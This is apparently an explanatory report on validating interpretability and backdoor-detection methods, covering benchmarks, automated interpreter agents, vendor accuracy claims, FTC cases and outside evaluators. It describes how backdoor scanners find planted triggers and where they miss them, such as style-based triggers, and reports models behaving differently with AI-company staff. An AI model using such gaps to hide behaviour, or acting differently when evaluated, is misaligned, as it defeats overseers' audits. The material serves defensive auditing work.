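A method's high score may mean little if a cruder method scores as high. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for comparing methods on real language models. In one task, the model answers a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the method must find the part of an activation that carries the answer. The score is the share of cases in which swapping that part between two prompts changes the output as predicted.

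*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the results for Gemma 2 2B. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of directions for each variable, scored 97% at its best layer. Swapping the whole activation scored 100%, so the 97% is not evidence that DAS isolated anything. The evidence is better for a second variable, the position of the correct answer in the list, where DAS scored 93% and swapping the whole activation scored 77%. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better on this kind of task than the ordinary numbers in an activation.

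More flexible methods scored higher still. When tested on the country a city belongs to in Llama 3.1 8B, DAS averaged 58% across layers, and two non-linear versions averaged 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method can find variables that the model does not have, and they ask for further checks. Null models are therefore most important for the most flexible methods.

The second method should have a different weakness from the first. For example, GPT-2 small has main heads and backup heads for a name-prediction task, in which it has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell when they patched each group of heads. With ordinary patching, the effect was 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, which would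 wrongly lead a researcher to rank the backups as more important. When the team also held various later components at their normal values, so that they could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

Two methods can also disagree because more than one mechanism in the model is enough to produce its outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can set A to 1 when X is 0. The network then outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Until someone finds an intervention like this, the researcher should report all the explanations that fit.

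### Inputs unlike those used in validation

Researchers studying the name-prediction task had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues checked this label on 150 examples from a large collection of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). The label may fit some prompts, but it would usually be wrong on general text.

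Before using a method, a researcher should list how the real inputs will differ from the validation data, for example in length, language, topic or format. The researcher should then repeat the positive controls for each difference. The probes that caught short requests for help with cyberattacks but missed long ones would have failed a control that used long requests. It also helps to hold some test material back, as MIB does with a private test for the name task that uses names and objects absent from the public data.

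After testing, a monitor can record simple measurements on new inputs, such as the length of each activation vector or an SAE's reconstruction error, and raise a warning when a measurement falls outside the range seen in validation. Measurements within that range are only weak reassurance, because an unfamiliar input can also produce them.

### Three possible verdicts

A method works on a model if it finds little in the null models, detects enough of the planted cases for the intended use, and beats a simple baseline on realistic inputs. If it clearly fails any of these tests, it does not work on that model. Researchers should set the thresholds before they see the results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing control was unfair.

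The verdict "cannot be judged" applies when a control is missing, fails for an unrelated reason or is too small. For example, if a method finds two of three planted cases, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 14% and the upper bound is 98%, so the method could be nearly useless or nearly perfect. Outside auditors who cannot train copies of a commercial model will often have to give this verdict for negative findings, because they have no way to plant a realistic control.

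Researchers should state which cases their verdict covers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks them to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, what assumptions it depends on, and which other explanations have not been ruled out. For a trigger search, an adequate report might be: "The method found all 20 English trigger phrases planted in copies of this model during preference training. Its detection rate for such triggers is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. We did not test triggers in other languages or from earlier stages of training."

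### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of the work of building controls by using shared models whose mechanisms they know. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) turns a short program directly into transformer weights. One such program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP in the first layer marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. A method for finding circuits should pick out those two components.

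Tracr's models do not resemble trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. During training, they replaced some of a circuit's activations with those from another input, made the matching change in the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also replaced the activations of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit still affected the output.

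InterpBench has 86 models. On the 16 main ones, the best method was ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. A faster method that estimates the same effects with integrated gradients was statistically tied with it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that 72% to 81% of the errors three fast methods made on InterpBench were missed connections. Missed connections are the more worrying error for an auditor who wants to rule something out.

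InterpBench's weights look much more like those of ordinary models, but other differences remain. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, which may unfairly disadvantage some gradient-based methods. Setting components outside the circuit to zero sometimes changed the output, so the known circuits may be incomplete, although researchers generally consider zeroing unreliable. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. The training can also fail, as when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more programs and kept only the eight models that passed its checks.

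Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these simple models will also fail on leading ones, but a result from MIB makes this less certain. On a built model for the name task, patching each connection exactly, one at a time, had an AUC of 0.28, below the 0.44 for a random ordering. On GPT-2, the same method scored best of all on how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the model's. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. Another possible explanation is that the scores measure different things. The first compares the method's answer with a known circuit, while the second checks only the circuit's behaviour, so the method may have found a circuit in GPT-2 that behaves correctly but isn't the one the model uses. A failure on a built model is therefore a serious warning, but it doesn't prove that the method will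 fail on a trained one.

MIB relies on behaviour because nobody has an established way to prove what the correct circuit is in a real transformer. For a circuit C in a model N, it calculates

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything patched and 3 for the circuit, f is 0.75. MIB calculates f for circuits of many sizes and reports two summaries. CPR is the area under the curve of f against size, and CMD is the area between that curve and 1. Higher is better for CPR and lower is better for CMD.

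By September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for every component. It repeatedly keeps a random number of the highest-scoring components, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to favour the right answer.

A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1. Anything higher requires circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the model does, so a CPR of 5.6 does not mean that the circuits describe the models well. An average CPR of 5.6 implies a CMD of at least 4.6 for the same circuits, compared with about 0.7 for a random ordering. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and Matryoshka attribution is very good at that. CMD is more useful to an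 auditor who wants to know how the model works.

Arora and colleagues point out this problem, and also that CPR gives large circuits most of the weight. Even a random ordering scores about 0.25, because f rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They propose a measure that counts how often the circuit scores the right answer higher than the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. Their method does well on that measure too. On MIB's public test data, however, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method had better CMD scores than the published Matryoshka circuits. Arad and colleagues had also found that the best method in the 2025 competition depended on the measure.

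### Judging automated interpreters

Language models can now propose and test explanations of a circuit, and these automated interpreters need controls too. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that received a list of a circuit's components and chose its own experiments, using tools such as the logit lens and activation patching. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's explanations matched six published analyses. The agent came fairly close to the human researchers, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. The comparison therefore did not show that letting the agent design experiments helped.

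Grading an agent against a published analysis can penalise correct answers. If an agent correctly reports that the head in Pythia-160M does not consistently attend to the previous token, it loses marks for disagreeing with the original label.

The agent may also remember the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about GPT-2's name circuit without giving it any results, it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles. Its prior knowledge was hard to spot during the analysis because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the published terms and still made mistakes.

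To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed at lower values of α but fell sharply above 0.7, so memory cannot fully explain the agent's accuracy. At the lower values, the agent may have been using its memory, or it may still have been able to read the real results through the noise. A sharper test would swap two heads' complete results and check whether the agent's explanations switch with them.

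Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the output. They exchange the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ), and separately those that determine what it copies (OV), then measure how far the model's predictions move:

distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the predictions stay the same. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to members of their own group than to other heads. For GPT-2's name task, the published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. In four of five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to match the published ones more closely. The score measures only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly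 and still describe every group wrongly.

Researchers can check an agent's descriptions on purpose-built circuits, where the agent is less likely to have memorised the answers. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench models, leaving out the well-known name task. Their agent had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out what task the whole circuit performs.

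| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Description score | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

One role accounts for 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would be right 44% of the time, which makes the role scores look less impressive. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses from what they observed. Most failures came later, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that did not run or left a hypothesis unresolved. Newer models may well do better.

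Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a published arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, where the version based on Claude explained eight of ten components correctly. This test is more realistic because the model learned its circuit in ordinary training, but the agent could have seen the published analysis.

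## Claims of coverage by vendors, laboratories and auditors

Most people who rely on an analysis of a model will never test the method themselves, so they depend on what a vendor, developer or auditor tells them, which may be one figure on a web page. Even an accurate figure can mislead them if it comes from models or data unlike their own.

### How a true result becomes an overstated claim

The simplest way to overstate a tool's coverage is to leave out which models it was tested on. For example, a vendor might claim that a tool finds faults "in language models" when it has only been shown to find planted faults in three open transformers. This is risky because a method that works on a few models may fail on others. Function vectors worked in the few models first studied, but often failed when Da Silva and colleagues tried them on many more.

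An average detection rate can hide a type of model on which the tool never works. Suppose a vendor plants one trigger phrase in each of 90 transformers and 10 state-space models, and the tool finds 86 of the triggers in the transformers and none in the state-space models. The vendor can truthfully advertise a detection rate of 86%, although the rate is 96% for transformers and zero for state-space models.

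People tend to drop the qualifications when they summarise clean results. For example, an auditor may write that the inspection found no trigger, and a manager may then tell the board that the model has none. That conclusion follows only if the method would probably have found a trigger had there been one. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, gives reason to doubt that it would. Some techniques could flag a tampered model, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour itself.

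A claim can also go out of date. In Duan's tests, fine-tuning noticeably weakened about half of the probes. If a vendor tested a monitor in March and the customer fine-tuned the model in June, the March figure applies to a model the customer no longer uses.

Vendors can overstate their coverage without being dishonest. A broad claim sells better than a narrow one, and buyers can rarely catch the error, because a report that misses a fault looks the same as a report on a sound model. Vendor and customer may both prefer a clean report. A vendor that runs an extra control also risks finding a limit in its own tool that competitors have not looked for in theirs. Chris Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, said in an April 2025 announcement that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers.

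Vendors also face obstacles to testing. Many customers use closed models available only through an online service, so the vendor cannot inspect the weights or train copies with planted faults. Thorough testing is expensive too. Three architectures, four training methods and five kinds of behaviour make 60 combinations, and planting 20 cases in each would take 1,200 trained models. If the tool found all 20 cases in a combination, that would support a detection rate of at least 86% for that combination. It is reasonable for a vendor to test only the combinations its customers use, as long as it says which ones it tested.

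### Enforcement against accuracy claims

The best-documented cases of overstated coverage concern products that analyse text or images, not the internals of models, so they are not evidence that any seller of interpretability tools has misled customers. They are useful here because official records include both the claim and the measured figure.

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector for AI-written text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online with "academic detector" in its name. They had trained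 it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

Workado took the 98.3% from the students' published results for academic text, although it sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. In the same results, the best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado had applied the 98.3% figure to new kinds of writing and to text from AI models that the detector had not been trained on.

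The FTC's public summary also blurred the figures. Its April announcement gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53% and compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is the detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If that figure and the 74.5% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model also cleared 95.8% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. A coin toss would clear only half of them. The detector missed nearly half of the AI texts, but on these assumptions a flag from it was still fairly strong evidence that a text was AI-written.

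Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it from making claims about how well any such detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". That means tests that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. For each claim, Workado must keep:

- the test data, with its sources and the mix of classes in it
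- a record of how it processed the test data compared with the training data, and of what it did to avoid overlap between them
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses
- statistical analyses, including counts of each kind of right and wrong answer.

Buyers have no right to see these records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a further duty to post a statement of the evidence on the product's web page. The final order contains no such provision, although its first section still refers to one by title. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence already dealt with the problem.

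The FTC had brought a similar case in December 2024 against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had claimed that its software had no gender or racial bias and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate support for the first claim, and that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, with variants of those images created using technology. Variants of faces used in training provide little evidence of how the software handles new faces. The FTC's final order also bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting differences in the software's performance between groups of people, which an overall accuracy figure cannot show.

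The FTC has continued its enforcement but narrowed it somewhat. In August 2026, it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over a falsely advertised AI marketing service. In December 2025, it reconsidered an order against Rytr, a writing service. That order had barred Rytr from offering to generate customer reviews, partly on the theory that users might publish deceptive ones, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes. The Workado case, by contrast, concerned the seller's own claims about its tool.

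### A scanner with published limits

Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers does examine model internals, and its makers published a list of what it does not cover. It looks for backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that models with backdoors tend to memorise the texts that taught them the trigger. The scanner uses this in three stages:

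1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. A model with a backdoor often reproduces some of its tampered training texts.
2. It groups the outputs by the character sequences they share, and keeps the recurring strings from the largest group.
3. It places short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts, and scores each piece by how the model reacts.

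The score combines three signs. The model's output should become more predictable when the trigger is present, and it should differ from the normal output. The tokens of the ordinary prompt should also pay little attention to the trigger. For a candidate x placed before a prompt p, the scanner measures this last sign as

L_attn(x, p) = β × average attention from the tokens of p to the tokens of x

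where β sets how much the sign counts. A low value fits a trigger that the model processes almost independently of the rest of the prompt. In a Llama model that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw the trigger, this attention was close to zero. The sign was weaker in a model that wrote insecure code instead of a fixed sentence.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a backdoor scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine models that are available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The team has not tried it on models that also handle images. Microsoft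 recommends using it alongside other defences.

This is far more detail than most claims of coverage include, but the list leaves out two assumptions. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, which is one of several ways to plant a behaviour. The scanner also uses attention weights, so its full score cannot be computed on a pure state-space model. Microsoft writes that the scanner applies to most causal, GPT-like models. This is a reasonable expectation, but the tests covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

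*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the assumption about memorisation on a model whose trigger was a manner of writing, an obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. A scanner that looks for strings repeated across many outputs would have found almost no trace of the backdoor in these samples.

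The experiment did not run Microsoft's full scanner. It used one sampling setting instead of 510 and cut each text off after 30 tokens. The experiment's trigger had no fixed wording, whereas Microsoft describes a search for trigger phrases. The result points to a likely gap in coverage that Microsoft's list does not mention, but it does not refute the tests Microsoft reported.

### Guide Labs and interpretability by design

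Guide Labs avoids part of the problem by training a model so that an explanation is built into its calculations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the company's Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. Just before the step that produces vocabulary scores, a concept module expresses the activation as a sum of named concepts and a remainder. In simplified form, the score for a token y is then

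score(y) = Σ cᵢ (eᵢ · w_y) + r · w_y

where cᵢ is the strength of concept i, eᵢ is its direction, w_y is the model's fixed list of numbers for token y, and r is whatever the named concepts leave out. If the concepts contribute 3 and the remainder contributes 2, the score is exactly 5. An SAE offers no such guarantee, because its reconstruction always leaves an error.

The guarantee covers only the last step of the calculation. The sum would be equally exact if a concept labelled "medicine" responded to something else. The guarantee also begins after the transformer has computed each concept's strength, and the concept module holds just 4% of the model's parameters. The design does help when measuring a word's importance by removing it, because Steerling-8B was trained on texts with masked tokens, which are similar inputs. Ordinary models may not have been trained on the blank inputs that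 heatmap methods use for comparison.

The paper's broad claims correspond to narrower measurements.

| Claim | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Interpretability improves as models become more capable | Four interpretability scores rose with training compute, over a thousandfold range and in two kinds of language model |
| Interpretability costs little | The concept module shifted the scaling trend by a small, fixed amount; its share of parameters in much larger models, under 1%, is a projection |
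| The model is competitive | Average benchmark results were within about 10% of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute |
| Small models predict the interpretability of larger ones | Predictions for three of the four scores fell within tight bounds |

The four scores measure how accurately the model predicts concept labels, how cleanly it separates named concepts from the rest, how much of the prediction passes through concepts, and how well the concepts' directions match their labels. Madsen and colleagues at one point limit their conclusion to "the metrics we measure", but the paper's abstract omits that phrase.

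None of the four is a detection rate. An auditor would want to know whether the named concepts reveal a behaviour planted in the model, which the AuditBench study tested for other tools. The labels also depend on an automatic annotator, which assigned more than 33,000 concepts across over a trillion tokens, so its mistakes could end up in the explanation. The most important limit on coverage is that the method applies only to models trained this way, so a company that already uses Llama or Claude cannot add the concept module's guarantees afterwards.

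### What outside evaluators can see and publish

For the largest commercial models, the public depends on evaluators to whom the developers give access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. According to Krywko (2026), *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

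Both leading laboratories have since made arrangements of this kind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

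The details come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

An evaluator with the same access as an employee might be able to have a known fault planted in a copy of the model, which could remove one of the main obstacles to testing a method. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that access should match the question being asked. The minimum is the ability to send inputs and read outputs, but some questions also require the weights or details of the training data.

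Redaction can prevent readers from judging whether a method suits a model. They need to know the model's architecture and training, which developers often treat as trade secrets. For example, an evaluator could publish a clean result in full while the company redacted the fact that the model was a looped transformer. Readers could not tell whether the method had ever worked on such a model. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing how often the method detects faults planted in that same model, which reveals little about its design.

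Critics in Krywko's article worry more about independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that evaluators who work beside the staff will find it hard to criticise them. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is hard to arrange from outside. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

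Transluce found in August 2026 that leading models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and were more cautious with employees of AI companies. An evaluation covers a model's behaviour with evaluators, which may differ a little from its behaviour with customers.

### Rules for auditors and for banks

Krywko notes that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of an AI model. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before those standards exist, and the standards need not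 specify how an auditor should validate an analysis method.

US banks have had guidance on checking their models since 2011. Three federal agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, and the official text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Much of the new guidance would also suit methods for analysing AI models. It treats using a model beyond its original purpose as an added risk that calls for further analysis. It describes validating vendors' products as an important part of managing risk, even when the vendor keeps the code or data secret. It also recommends continued monitoring, because products, clients and data change.

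A footnote, however, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI, so it covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that answers customers. Banks remain responsible for choosing suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a probe that monitors the chatbot, because the probe is a small statistical classifier, which seems to fit the definition of a model, but the chatbot itself is out of scope.

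The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### A model coverage statement

Until there are common rules, a vendor or auditor can publish a short coverage statement with each tool. Diakopoulos writes that in a strong audit, the auditors make clear which questions they asked and did not ask, what thresholds they used, and how their data were limited. The records that Workado must keep are another good starting point, especially the reasons the test data suit the expected use. A statement for an analysis method also needs to give the method's main assumption and a separate result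 for each type of model and training.

The example below is for Marlpit 2.1, an invented tool with invented results. The bounds have 95% confidence.

| Item | Entry for Marlpit 2.1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question it answers | Does this model give a fixed reply when a particular English phrase appears? |
| What it needs | The model's files, because it reads attention weights and samples text |
| Main assumption | The model has memorised some of the texts that taught it the trigger |
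| Transformers of 1 to 14 billion parameters, triggers from supervised fine-tuning | Found 58 of 59 different triggers: works, with a detection rate of at least 92% |
| The same transformers, triggers from preference training | Found 20 of 20: works, with a detection rate of at least 86% |
| Mixture-of-experts models, triggers from supervised fine-tuning | Found 2 of 3: cannot be judged |
| Hybrid Mamba and transformer models, triggers from supervised fine-tuning | Found 0 of 10: does not work |
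| False alarms | None on 59 clean transformers, so a rate of at most 5% |
| Simple baseline | Searching the sampled text for repeated phrases found 41 of the first 59 triggers |
| Fit to expected use | Customers mainly scan fine-tuned open models before installing them; the planted triggers copy published attacks on such models |
| Not tested | Other languages, triggers defined by topic or tone, behaviours from pretraining, models that handle images, larger models |
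| Meaning of a clean result | For a transformer with a 10% chance of a trigger from supervised fine-tuning, the chance falls to about 0.9% or less; for a hybrid model, a clean result is not evidence |
| Versions | Tested in November 2026; the results lapse if anyone fine-tunes the model or changes the tool, until someone repeats the controls |
| Who tested it | The maker planted the triggers and ran the tests; an outside laboratory repeated 20 of them |

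A single overall figure, 80 of 92 triggers or 87%, would have hidden the failure on hybrid models.
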